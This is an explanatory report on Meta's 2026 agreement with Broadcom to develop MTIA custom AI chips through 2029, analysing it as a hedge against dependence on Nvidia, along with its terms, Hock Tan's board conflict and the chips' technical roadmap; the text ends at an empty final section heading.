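# Meta's chip deal with Broadcom through 2029: a hedge against dependence on Nvidia, and how the market reacted

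## What is a custom AI chip, and why do large buyers want an alternative to Nvidia?

On 14 April 2026, Meta and the American chip company Broadcom announced that they would develop several more generations of Meta's own AI processor, the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA). Their plans run through 2029 and begin with a commitment of more than one gigawatt of equipment. MTIA is a custom chip, an AI processor that one buyer orders for its own workloads. Such chips are also called ASICs, or XPUs by Broadcom. Most companies that need computing for AI instead buy general-purpose processors, mainly from Nvidia, and Meta buys a great many of those too. Broadcom's shares rose on the news. Judging that reaction, and how far the deal reduces Meta's dependence on Nvidia, requires knowing what work a custom chip can take over and why Nvidia is hard to do without.

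### What the chips do

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, carries out many calculations at once. Nvidia made its name selling GPUs for video games, and the same technology now trains and runs AI models in data centres (Koh, 2026, *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*). An AI model consists largely of big tables of numbers, called matrices, and running the model means multiplying them together again and again. *AI Chip Architectures* (Peake) describes a transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots, as a sequence of these matrix multiplications with simpler operations in between. GPUs suit this work because each multiplication splits into thousands of independent pieces, which a chip with thousands of small calculating units can process quickly.

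Nvidia has to sell the same GPU to customers who simulate the weather and to others whose models will look quite different in three years, so it devotes part of the silicon to flexible control and to number formats that AI rarely needs. Custom chips leave much of this out. The best-known ones, Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium, arrange their multipliers in a grid called a systolic array. Each unit passes its result straight to its neighbour instead of sending it to memory and fetching it back. Moving data takes time and electricity, so the grid does more multiplication per watt. However, it may suit the buyer's models badly if their structure changes.

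How much a custom chip saves depends on what it is compared with. Peake cites a 2018 lecture by the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson, in which Google's first TPU ran neural networks with 29 times the throughput of a CPU (an ordinary central processor) and 80 times the energy efficiency. But CPUs are poorly suited to this work, and Nvidia has since built dedicated matrix units into its GPUs, so the gap between a custom chip and a current Nvidia product should be smaller.

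It also depends on whether the chip is used for training or inference. Training builds a model from data. Thousands of chips repeatedly run examples through the model, measure the error, adjust the model's numbers and exchange results. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. A chatbot produces its answer a fragment at a time, and for each fragment the chip must read the model's numbers from memory again, so memory speed often limits how fast it can respond. Training is typically limited by calculation speed, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much AI hardware exists and who owns it.

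Ranking and recommendation models choose which posts and advertisements each user sees. Like chatbots, they require both training and inference, but the work is different. Each time someone refreshes a feed, the model looks up entries for the user and each candidate post in enormous tables, then does comparatively little arithmetic to predict whether the user will respond. This requires plenty of memory and a very quick answer. For Meta, the work is also steady and huge in scale. Steadiness matters because a chip commonly takes about two years to go from first design to volume production, and its designers have to guess what it will be running by then.

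### From design to data centre

Several companies help make any AI chip. The work starts with the architecture, which specifies the chip's calculating units, how much memory sits beside them and how data moves between the two. Physical design turns that plan into an exact layout of billions of transistors and wires. Nvidia does both for its GPUs. According to Epoch AI, Google designs the high-level architecture of its TPU, while Broadcom handles the physical design and the supply chain, including the manufacturing orders. Commercially, Google buys the TPU from Broadcom.

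The finished layout goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. For advanced AI processors, this is mainly TSMC of Taiwan, which makes both Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits right beside the processor, comes from three suppliers: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit, and TSMC does much of this step too. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, on sale since late 2024, each combine two pieces of processor silicon in a single package.

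Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro mount the packages on boards with ordinary processors and networking gear. Nvidia also has a rack-sized system, the NVL72, that connects 72 GPUs. The data centre's owner then has to provide power and cooling before anything can run. Delivered chips may have to wait for this, and Epoch AI counts them even if they are not yet switched on. Signed orders are even further from working capacity because the chips have yet to be delivered.

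### Why orders come in gigawatts

A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts. Chip buyers now measure orders in gigawatts partly because electricity limits a site. A grid connection can take years to get, and it caps how much equipment the building can hold. Long contracts also cover chips that do not exist yet, so two companies planning through 2029 cannot sensibly fix a number of units or a unit price, but they can agree on how much power the equipment will draw. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, has commitments of six gigawatts each from OpenAI and Meta, Peake notes. Stock analysts then convert gigawatts into dollars. In a forecast that appears in IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*, Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley expected Google to sell 3.2 gigawatts of TPU systems in 2027 for $84 billion, or roughly $26 billion per gigawatt.

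Power is a poor measure of how many chips a buyer gets, and an even poorer measure of how much computing those chips can do. Epoch AI compares chips in H100-equivalents. A chip's H100-equivalent is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The table uses Epoch AI's listed power ratings and capacities for five chips to calculate how many of each could run on one gigawatt of chip power, and how much computing they would provide.

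| Chip | Rated power (watts) | Capacity (H100 = 1) | Chips in 1 GW (millions) | H100-equivalents in 1 GW (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 400 | 0.32 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 500 | 0.67 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Nvidia H100 | 700 | 1.00 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| AMD MI300X | 750 | 1.32 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Google TPU v6e | 380 | 0.93 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

None of these chips is the newest in its line, and age explains part of the spread, since the A100 dates from 2020. Still, a gigawatt can power three times as much computing with the chip at the bottom of the table as with the one at the top.

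It is also unclear whether the gigawatt covers only the chips or the whole data centre. The figures above use each chip's thermal design power, roughly the most it can draw continuously. A whole data centre draws about twice the total for its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, because servers, networks and cooling need electricity too. An order for "one gigawatt" therefore means about half as many chips if the parties are counting the whole data centre.

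Two chips with the same rated peak speed can do different amounts of useful work because they differ in memory size, memory speed and software quality, and which one performs better depends on the job. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks over many steps) grew 4.6-fold while rated computing grew only 2.6-fold. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the power needs of all the chips in Epoch AI's database at over 10 gigawatts in January 2026. An order of one gigawatt is therefore large, but no longer exceptional by the end of 2026.

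### Nvidia's position

In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, about double that of a year before. Data-centre products brought in $107.6 billion of that, up 110%. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods, was 74.8%. The company forecast a margin of 71–72% for the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of its regulatory filing. Nvidia increasingly sells whole systems, and Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, points out that their memory, networking and other parts have different cost structures, so the lower margin need not mean that rivals are pushing prices down.

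Estimates of Nvidia's market share vary. Koh reports industry estimates of around 80% for high-end data-centre chips. Epoch AI puts Nvidia at over 60% of total AI computing capacity, and *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (Hindustan Times, 2026) likewise gave about three-fifths in November 2026. The lower figure is more useful here because it measures computing capacity rather than sales and includes the TPUs that Google keeps for itself. Epoch AI also publishes its method, which divides Nvidia's reported revenue by estimated prices. Its model estimates that Nvidia had shipped about 2.5 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025, some 15% below the three million reported by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Epoch AI leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's custom chips, which slightly inflates Nvidia's share, but it judges that those programmes produce far fewer chips than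 Google's or Amazon's.

A few large companies buy much of what Nvidia sells. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Buyers of that size, often called hyperscalers, can usually press a supplier on price. But Nvidia also has many other customers. In the October quarter, hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of its data-centre revenue, while specialised AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises spent $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. With so much demand from others, any one hyperscaler has limited power to lower prices by threatening to buy less.

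Leaving Nvidia altogether is expensive, mainly because of software. CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, includes many ready-made routines for the calculations used in AI. Engineers build on those routines, and over the years a company's whole codebase comes to depend on Nvidia hardware. To move to another chip, the company has to find or write replacements, tune them until they run at a decent speed, and track down the resulting errors. Koh notes that even a cheaper or faster rival may therefore not be worth the trouble.

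Networking also ties buyers to Nvidia. Large models run across many chips that must constantly exchange data, and a slow link leaves expensive processors idle. Nvidia sells the links and switches together with its GPUs, so a rival must match more than the GPU to offer an equivalent product. Networking made up 18% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in one quarter of 2025. *Competition heats up to challenge Nvidia's AI chip dominance* quotes Dylan Patel, head of the consultancy SemiAnalysis, calling the company "a three-headed dragon" for its combination of chips, networking and software.

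These costs matter less to a large company than to a small one. A company that runs one ranking model on hundreds of thousands of chips can rewrite its software once and spread the expense over all of them. Google has gone furthest with custom chips. Its TPUs supply about three quarters of its computing, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, while every other hyperscaler relies mainly on Nvidia.

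### Three risks, and what a hedge does about them

Price is the most visible risk in relying on one supplier. Epoch AI estimates that a B200, a Blackwell-generation GPU, costs about $6,400 to produce, and Huang said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. Some of the difference pays for Nvidia's research and software, but a large buyer can reasonably ask whether it could do that work itself for less, or pay a company like Broadcom a smaller margin to do it.

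A chip shortage can hurt a company more than high prices, because without chips it cannot run its models at all. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), updated in November, still describes demand for AI chips as outstripping supply. Nvidia is booking supply far ahead, and its commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the October quarter. This should help Nvidia's customers, but it may leave less foundry and memory capacity for other companies' chips.

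Poor fit is the hardest of the risks to measure. A buyer of general-purpose GPUs pays for features that its workload may never use. *‘Those two jobs need different physics’* (Athow and Hale, 2026) is an interview with the head of Rebellions, a chip maker that competes with Nvidia, who argues that training and inference need different chips. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Nvidia's conduct lends him some support. Peake reports that Nvidia spent $20 billion to bring in the team and technology of Groq, a designer of inference chips. But *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) describes Nvidia's lead as spreading from training into inference, which would be odd if its products suited inference badly. Nvidia does not report training and inference revenue separately, so its accounts cannot settle the question.

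A hedge is a position that limits the loss if another position goes wrong. Here the risk is reliance on Nvidia, and the hedge is a second source of computing. Suppose a buyer gets 80% of its computing from Nvidia and 20% from its own chips, at the same cost per unit. If Nvidia raises its prices by 10%, the buyer's bill still goes up by 8%. The larger benefit is in bargaining, since a buyer with a working alternative can credibly threaten to move its next order. That threat is credible only for work the alternative can do, so a chip that ranks advertisements gives its owner little leverage over the price of GPUs for training a chatbot.

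Hedging against dependence on a supplier, unlike replacing it, doesn't require buying less from it. If a company doubles its total computing while Nvidia's share drops from 90% to 70%, it ends up with over 50% more Nvidia equipment than before, and the hedge may still be working well. Like insurance, a hedge costs money even when nothing goes wrong, because the company has to pay for the design team and the software even when GPUs are cheap and plentiful. It also protects only against problems that the two sources don't share. A custom chip can spare its owner a price rise by Nvidia, but if TSMC stops production, the supply of both GPUs and custom chips stops.

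## What did Meta and Broadcom agree in April 2026?

The two announcements of 14 April 2026 combine a commitment of more than one gigawatt with plans that extend years further. They leave much unclear about how firmly each company is bound, which matters because the deal protects Meta only if the chips arrive. Most of the detail that distinguishes the commitment from the plans came later, from Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan.

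### The announced terms

Meta described the deal as an expanded partnership with Broadcom to develop "multiple generations" of MTIA chips, but did not say how many or which would come first. In March, Meta had published a roadmap of four new chips. One of them, the MTIA 300, was already running Meta's ranking and recommendation models, and the other three were due through 2027, as Babu reported for Reuters. At least part of the April deal therefore supports a plan that Meta already had. An agreement that lasts through 2029 would also have to cover later chips not on that roadmap.

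In early March, Tan told investors to expect a big boost from the next MTIA chip, although some analysts had recently raised concerns about its development, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The April announcement at least showed that Meta was continuing the programme.

Broadcom will work on chip design, advanced packaging and networking. The chips will use Broadcom's XPU platform, which combines the customer's own circuits with standard blocks for logic, memory and fast data connections, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Meta with custom silicon through 2029*. Parts of each finished MTIA chip will thus be Broadcom's technology. When Deutsche Bank analyst Ross Seymore asked about racks on Broadcom's earnings call of 3 June, Tan answered, "No rack. It's all chips," according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Meta therefore needs other companies to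 build the servers.

The deal might lead Meta to buy less networking equipment from Nvidia, even where it keeps Nvidia's processors. Broadcom will supply Ethernet technology for links within racks, between racks and between data centres, Tom's Hardware reports. Ethernet is the common standard for connecting computers, and many companies make equipment for it. Meta wrote that Broadcom's technology would connect its AI clusters, and did not limit this to clusters of MTIA chips, so some of the equipment could link GPUs. This is an inference from one broad sentence, and Meta gave no figures.

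Meta announced a commitment that "exceeds 1GW" and called it the first phase of a multi-gigawatt rollout. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke of "multiple gigawatts over time" but gave no figure or date. Meta's wording does not make clear who has committed to what. Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Broadcom Deepen Ties on Chips; Tan Departs Meta Board* (2026) describes a commitment to develop chips that will provide this capacity, which is weaker than a commitment to buy them.

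Tom's Hardware estimates that the deal covers hundreds of thousands of processors, but says the companies would not give exact volumes. The estimate is plausible. If each chip drew 1,000 watts and the rest of the data centre drew another 1,000 watts per chip, one gigawatt would run 500,000 chips.

The 2029 date in the headlines comes from Broadcom, which wrote in its release of "plans to extend through 2029". Meta gave no end date. Babu nevertheless wrote that the announcement "extends the tie-up until 2029", and Tom's Hardware wrote that Broadcom "will supply" chips through that year, both presenting a plan as a settled term. The plan may amount to little more than an intention to keep working together on chips for 2028 and 2029. That would be reasonable, since Meta cannot yet know what models those chips will have to run.

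### What is ordered, expected and hoped for

Tan gave investors firmer numbers on the June call. He discussed the subject again on the next earnings call, on 2 September, according to StatementDog's transcript, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. The table sorts the companies' statements by level of commitment.

| Amount or period | What the companies said | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GW of chips and networking | Broadcom has received the order and will start delivery in the second half of 2027 (Tan, June) | Ordered |
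| 3 GW through the end of 2028 | "We expect to deploy" (Tan, June); "line of sight" (Tan, September) | Expected |
| Several gigawatts, no date | "Multiple gigawatts over time" (Zuckerberg, April) | Hoped for |
| Further chips through 2029 | "Plans to extend" (Broadcom, April) | Hoped for |

The 3 GW appears to include the 1 GW that Meta has ordered. Broadcom has said it expects the remaining 2 GW or so, but it has not announced an order for it.

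Tan used stronger language about other customers. In June he said that Broadcom had a "contractual commitment" to deploy 1.3 GW for OpenAI in 2027, and that Google had committed to a very substantial sum. For Meta's 3 GW he said only "expect". He made the OpenAI and Meta statements about a minute apart in his prepared remarks, so the difference in wording was probably deliberate. His September phrase, "line of sight", is no firmer, because it usually describes business that a company can foresee but has not necessarily booked.

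Even the gigawatt on order may not be running on time. In June, Joe Moore of Morgan Stanley asked why Broadcom had taken over $30 billion of AI orders in one quarter when it had shipped only $10.8 billion. Tan answered that customers were ordering early because they knew they had to line up power and buildings before delivery. Meta's order fits that description, with at least a year between the order and the first chips. Tan gave only a starting date for the deliveries. If they began in July 2027 and had to total 3 GW by the end of 2028, Broadcom would need to deliver 2 GW a year.

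The published dates are hard to reconcile, however, because some MTIA chips should arrive well before the first deliveries on the gigawatt order. *Meta to put its own AI chip into production in September* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Reuters report of that plan. On the September call, Tan said he expected production shipments of an MTIA chip within Broadcom's current quarter, and three generations of the chip by the end of 2027. Meta's March roadmap schedules mass deployment of the MTIA 450 for early 2027, also before those deliveries.

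Most likely, the early chips belong to separate, smaller orders and the 1 GW order is for a later generation. Tan did not explain this in his prepared remarks. But in September he spread the 3 GW across all three generations, so the early shipments may count towards that total. If they do, somewhat less than 2 GW remains to be ordered, and the pace Broadcom has to reach in 2028 is slightly lower.

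### The 2-nanometre claim

In its release, Broadcom also claims the "first 2nm AI compute accelerator". Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing process after a length, and 2 nanometres was TSMC's most advanced at the time of the deal. The number no longer matches the size of any part of a transistor, but a newer process usually allows more calculation for the same electricity, which matters to a buyer whose sites are short of power.

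AMD had made its own 2nm plans public six months earlier, in October 2025, when its chief executive, Lisa Su, confirmed that TSMC's 2nm process would produce the main computing parts of the MI450 series, according to Gülen (2025) in *Can AMD's 2nm AI chip finally challenge Nvidia's dominance?* Tom's Hardware expected AMD to reach the new process before Nvidia, in *AMD will beat Nvidia to launching AI GPUs*. In *AMD CEO Shows Off Worlds First 2nm Chips*, Mujtaba credited AMD with the world's first 2nm chips, a distinction Broadcom also claims, and reported that they were in production for shipment in the second half of 2026.

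AMD's product page lists the MI455X with a launch date of 23 July 2026 and both 2nm and 3nm processes. AMD sells the chip in a 72-chip rack called Helios. Helios was in full production by the launch, with shipments due to start at the end of the third quarter, according to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026).

SemiAnalysis doubted AMD's schedule, but AMD's Anush Elangovan publicly insisted that the MI455X was on target. HotHardware's *AMD Says Report Of Delayed Instinct MI455X AI Accelerator Launch* cautiously supports him, but notes that "shipments" can mean anything from early test chips to high-volume deliveries.

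Broadcom's claim has the same weakness. "First" could refer to a finished design, a working sample or a delivery in volume, and Broadcom doesn't identify the MTIA generation. If Broadcom means a chip that arrives with the 1 GW order, AMD should be ahead by nine months or more. If it means the chip it expected to ship in autumn 2026, the two companies are too close to rank without delivery dates. A narrower claim would be easier to defend, such as the first custom chip on the 2nm process or the first accelerator without 3nm parts. As worded, the claim is unproven, and it is probably wrong if it refers to volume deliveries.

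Meta left it out of its own announcement. The company also has little reason to care whether Broadcom or AMD wins, because by July it was testing workloads on AMD's Helios racks, according to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026). Meta may well end up with 2nm chips from both.

### Hock Tan's seat on Meta's board

For two years, Tan sat on Meta's board while running Broadcom. Meta (2024) announced in February 2024 that he would join the board. On 8 April 2026, six days before the companies announced their deal, he told Meta that he would not stand for re-election.

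Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing American companies use to report important events, gives no reason for Tan's departure from the board. It covers him and Tracey Travis, another departing director, in two sentences. But in its public announcement, Meta attributed Tan's departure to the scale of the partnership and said he would become an adviser on its custom chip roadmap and infrastructure investments. Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, was still a Meta director when the two companies announced the deal. Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) AGM 2026 summary* (2026) notes that he retired at the annual meeting on 27 May.

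As a director, Tan had to act in the interests of both Meta and Broadcom and their shareholders, but a lower chip price benefits Meta's shareholders at the expense of Broadcom's. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) put its payments to Broadcom in 2025 at about $2.3 billion, covering components bought directly and indirectly, as well as design, development and engineering services. Meta did not split the total between components and services, so it reveals little about the cost of an MTIA chip. Meta paid Tan $543,272 as a director that year, mostly in shares.

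Meta's audit and privacy committee must approve any transaction above $120,000 in which a director has a material interest. Tan sat on that committee. If a transaction involves a committee member, that member must withdraw from the review or another committee must take it over. The board also considered Meta's dealings with Broadcom and concluded that they did not interfere with Tan's independent judgement.

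These rules stop a director from approving his own company's contract, but they do less to keep information from him. A director who leaves the room for one decision may still learn what Meta plans to spend, how well its other chips perform and what it intends to buy from Broadcom's competitors.

Tom's Hardware reads Tan's move to an advisory role as a likely attempt to avoid a conflict of interest. The move resolves the formal conflict, since he no longer votes on Meta's affairs or owes it a director's duties. But he still has a commercial conflict, because he now advises Meta on the products Broadcom sells to it. Meta has good reasons to want his advice, and suppliers often help customers plan, but he is unlikely to warn Meta that it is ordering too many custom chips. Meta did not say in the announcement or the 8-K whether it would pay him, how long he would serve or what he would be allowed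 to see.

His departure may also make it harder for outsiders to track what Meta pays Broadcom. Meta published the $2.3 billion figure because he had an interest in the payments while he was a director. Deliveries on the 1 GW order start more than a year after he left the board, so Meta will probably not have to report those payments in the same way.

### What the companies did not disclose

Neither company gave a price. Bloomberg Law calls the partnership "multibillion-dollar" and reports, citing a person familiar with the arrangement, that the rollout is expected to be worth billions. Broadcom's investors have a rule of thumb of $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, varying by project. On the June call, Joshua Buchalter of TD Cowen attributed that range to earlier remarks by Tan, who did not dispute it and said that Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt would rise with each chip generation.

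Broadcom's forecasts imply a lower figure of about $11.5 billion per gigawatt. In June, Tan planned to ship about 10 GW in 2027, and in September he forecast AI revenue of about $115 billion for that year. The estimate is rough because Broadcom's fiscal year ends about two months before the calendar year and the revenue includes networking equipment for other systems. Across the full range of estimates, Meta's first gigawatt would cost five to nine times what Meta paid Broadcom in 2025.

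The companies also did not disclose what happens if either fails to meet its commitments. Meta might be able to cancel at little cost, or it might have to pay for chips it no longer wants. Broadcom might or might not owe compensation for late delivery. These terms affect how well the hedge works. If Meta can cancel easily, it could go back to GPUs if MTIA disappointed, but Broadcom would have less reason to reserve scarce manufacturing capacity for it. A strict obligation to buy would secure the supply, but Meta would have to buy the chips even if its models changed in ways that did not suit them.

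The agreement looks unlikely to be exclusive, although neither company has ruled that out. Meta describes its approach to AI chips as a portfolio. In July, *Meta, MediaTek, TSMC push AI chips to challenge Google* (Liu, 2026) cited anonymous industry sources who expected Broadcom and Qualcomm to remain key partners of Meta, and who also named MediaTek and Arm. Their list does not show that any of these companies works on MTIA itself. But Broadcom does not seem to insist on exclusivity elsewhere. Tan said in June that he fully expected Google to have "some diversity of sources" for its chips, despite its long-term agreement with Broadcom.

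Who owns the designs would matter most if Meta wanted to leave Broadcom. Meta presumably owns the architecture its engineers devise, and Broadcom the standard blocks it brings from its XPU platform. Either company could own the physical layout, which joins the two. If Meta had no right to take that layout to another design company, it would have to commission a new one and find substitutes for Broadcom's blocks. A new chip takes about two years, so Meta would need to start looking for a replacement long before it stopped buying from Broadcom.

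## What can Meta's own chips do?

Most of the MTIA chips in Meta's data centres help choose posts and advertisements. The generations that follow from late 2026 are designed mainly to run chatbots and other generative AI. Meta has published many specifications for these later chips but few measurements. No chip on its current roadmap is designed mainly to train large language models, the kind behind chatbots. MTIA therefore already gives Meta an alternative to Nvidia for ranking posts and advertisements, and may give it one for running chatbots from 2027.

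### From a discarded chip to wide use

Meta started developing MTIA in 2020 and planned a full rollout for 2022. By then the chip looked less viable, and the company decided not to use it widely, according to Joshi in *Meta AI Chip Targeted Recommenders*. *Meta scraps advanced AI training chip after design roadblocks* (Çıtak, 2026) is probably describing the same chip when it recounts that Meta dropped an inference chip after disappointing small-scale tests, then turned to billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs in 2022. Meta still presented MTIA in May 2023, explaining that GPUs were not always efficient enough for its recommendation models (Meta, 2023). It did not name the GPU in its performance comparison, but SemiAnalysis asked around and concluded that it came from Nvidia's Ampere generation, which was already old.

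Meta's second-generation chip, MTIA 2i (since renamed MTIA 200), did go into wide use. It runs trained ranking models for billions of users, according to *Meta's Second Generation AI Chip* (Coburn, Tang and colleagues, 2025). Its engineers built it to cut costs, which they put at 44% below those of GPUs, and to reduce the risk from unpredictable GPU supplies, so Meta already saw the chip partly as a hedge. Meta reports in *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) that it had put hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips into production by March 2026.

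Large-scale use exposed problems that the designers had not foreseen or had left unresolved. MTIA 200 uses cheap memory without built-in error correction, and 24% of the 1,700 servers Meta checked had memory errors. Coburn and colleagues report that Meta had to switch on a less efficient form of correction, which reduced throughput by 10–15%. A design flaw also made some servers lose contact with their chips under heavy load, and engineers worked around it with a firmware update.

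Meta could make that repair quickly because it controlled the design. It released 23 firmware updates across its MTIA chips in 2024, compared with one or two a year for GPUs from other companies.

### Why ranking suits MTIA and chatbots need more bandwidth

A recommendation system narrows its choices in stages. A simple model cuts about a million candidate posts or advertisements to some ten thousand, a second model reduces those to hundreds, and a more elaborate one scores the last hundred or so. The model looks up users and posts in embedding tables, which typically make up about 90% of its size, but each request needs only a few of their rows. The rest of the model is small enough for the chip to keep much of it in nearby memory and reuse it.

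MTIA 200 takes advantage of this with 256 megabytes of SRAM, very fast memory on the chip itself, backed by LPDDR, which is cheaper and slower. The SRAM delivers 2.7 terabytes per second and the LPDDR only 0.2, so the chip is fast as long as most of the data it needs is already in SRAM. Coburn and colleagues found that the data was there more than 95% of the time for the model's main calculations and 40–60% of the time for lookups in the embedding tables. Meta could therefore leave out high-bandwidth memory, which is expensive and uses more power.

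The design also limits how engineers can change their models. Meta's engineers proposed tripling one type of input to an important advertising model, but this cut throughput on MTIA 200 by 90% because the working data no longer fitted in SRAM. They added two small layers instead, which improved quality by a similar amount.

Large language models don't suit this design, because the chip has to reread the model for every token, or fragment of text, that it produces. A model with seven billion numbers, at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes. That is over 50 times the capacity of the SRAM, so the chip has to read the model from LPDDR, which takes 68 milliseconds at 204.8 gigabytes per second. Meta's limit was 60 milliseconds per token, and Llama 2 7B, a model of this size, missed it. The model met the limit for processing the user's prompt, because a chip can work on all the tokens of a prompt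 together and so reads the model far less often.

More bandwidth shortens the read time. The MTIA 400, at 9.2 terabytes per second, reads the same 14 gigabytes in about 1.5 milliseconds. Larger models need that speed. Llama 3 405B, stored at half a byte per number, would take about 22 milliseconds to read on one MTIA 400 and 7 on one MTIA 500. These are minimum times, and in practice Meta would divide a model of this size among several chips.

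### The roadmap of March 2026

The table compares the four chips on Meta's March roadmap with the first two generations, MTIA 100 and 200. Figures for the first two come from Coburn and colleagues. Those for the later chips come from Meta's roadmap and coverage in SiliconANGLE (2026), xpu.pub (2026) and Wccftech's *Meta ‘Sprays Out’ Four MTIA AI Chips in Two Years*. Some values are calculated from the percentage increases Meta gave from one chip to the next. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second.

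| Chip | Main purpose | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Peak speed at 16 bits (petaflops) | Peak speed at lowest precision (petaflops) | Status or planned date, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 100 | Ranking inference | 32–64 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.10 (8-bit) | Never widely used |
| MTIA 200 | Ranking inference | 64–128 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.35 (8-bit) | In production |
| MTIA 300 | Ranking training | 216 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 (8-bit) | In production |
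| MTIA 400 | Generative AI and ranking | 288 | 9.2 | 3 | 12 (4-bit) | Lab tests complete |
| MTIA 450 | Generative inference | 288 | 18.4 | 3.5 | 21 (4-bit) | Early 2027 |
| MTIA 500 | Generative inference | Up to 516 | 27.6 | 5 | 30 (4-bit) | 2027 |

Power has also risen steeply, from 35 watts for MTIA 100 to 85 watts for MTIA 200 and, according to SiliconANGLE, 1,700 watts for MTIA 500. Per watt, MTIA 500 has almost seven times the memory bandwidth of MTIA 200 but only about 1.4 times the 16-bit speed. Most of the increase in 16-bit speed therefore comes from building a much larger device. The gain in bandwidth comes from a change in design, and it is the gain that matters for running chatbots.

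Meta told Molla that MTIA 400, 450 and 500 could handle all its workloads, but that it would use them mainly for generative inference into 2027 (*Meta doubles down on custom inference chips after reportedly scrapping training chip*). On paper, MTIA 400 has more memory bandwidth than Nvidia's Blackwell and as much memory as the later Blackwell Ultra, according to xpu.pub. Meta promised that MTIA 450 would have far more bandwidth than "existing leading commercial products", but it was comparing the chip with products available in March 2026. By the time MTIA 450 is in service, Meta should also be receiving Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin.

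### How the chips work

An MTIA chip does its calculations on a grid of processing elements, 64 of them in MTIA 200 and 72 in MTIA 300. Each element has its own small memory, two simple processor cores that direct the work, and several units that each perform one type of operation. The newer chips have spare elements, so Meta can still use a chip when a manufacturing defect disables an element.

To multiply two matrices, the cores divide them into tiles small enough for local memory. A data-movement unit fetches the tiles. The multiplication unit, which Meta calls the dot product engine, holds one tile in place while the other streams past it. A reduction engine adds the partial results and passes them to a neighbouring element where necessary, and another unit applies the simpler function that comes next. Because the units work on different tiles at the same time, the multipliers are rarely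 idle. On large matrices, MTIA 200 reached more than 92% of its theoretical peak.

Lower precision makes the same hardware faster. A number stored in 4 bits takes a quarter of the memory and bandwidth of a 16-bit number, and the circuits that multiply it can be smaller. But four bits can represent only 16 values, so the MX formats in the newer chips give each block of numbers a shared scale that fits those values to the range of numbers in that block. MTIA 400 runs four times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, and MTIA 450 six times as fast.

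Whether Meta can use that speed depends on the models. MTIA 200's multiplication unit runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, but Meta kept most of its ranking models at 16 bits. Converting the numbers used up part of the gain, the improvement for a whole model was often only a few per cent, and some layers lost accuracy. In its plans for 2027, Meta assumes generative models will lose less quality at low precision, and it says its own number formats preserve that quality.

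The main novelty of MTIA 300 is its network connection. Training a ranking model means spreading its embedding tables over many chips, sometimes hundreds, which exchange rows and corrections at every step. In a typical GPU server, this traffic passes over a link to a separate network card, and the GPU uses some of its calculating units to manage the exchange. MTIA 300 has two network chiplets, separate pieces of silicon inside the chip's package, each with six network controllers. It also has 16 message engines, small processors that manage the traffic and add up numbers as they arrive, which leaves the main grid free.

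Bland, Antunes and colleagues (2026) report in *HCCL* that eight of the twelve controllers initially connect the 16 chips in a rack, two connect the rack to other racks, and two are in reserve. Meta can change this division by rewiring the network, without a new chip.

### Shared racks and a new chip every six months

MTIA 400, 450 and 500 all use the same chassis, rack and network equipment. The network joins 72 chips into one group, as in Nvidia's NVL72. Meta can cool the racks with a system that combines air and liquid, which speeds up installation in older data centres. Meta can therefore replace an old generation with a new one without waiting for new racks or a different building.

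Meta says it can now ship a new chip about every six months. A design can still take two years to reach production, but the company works on several at once and reuses parts. For example, it can upgrade the compute chiplet while keeping the network chiplet, and choose a different manufacturing process for each. MTIA 500 is more modular than MTIA 400, with four small compute chiplets instead of two larger ones.

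Releasing chips quickly reduces the risk that they will suit future models poorly, because a wrong guess does less damage if a successor is only six months away. But Meta has to test each chip and adapt its software to it, and has less time to recover the expense before the next one arrives. Meta argues that the benefits can offset these drawbacks, but gives no figures.

### What Meta has measured

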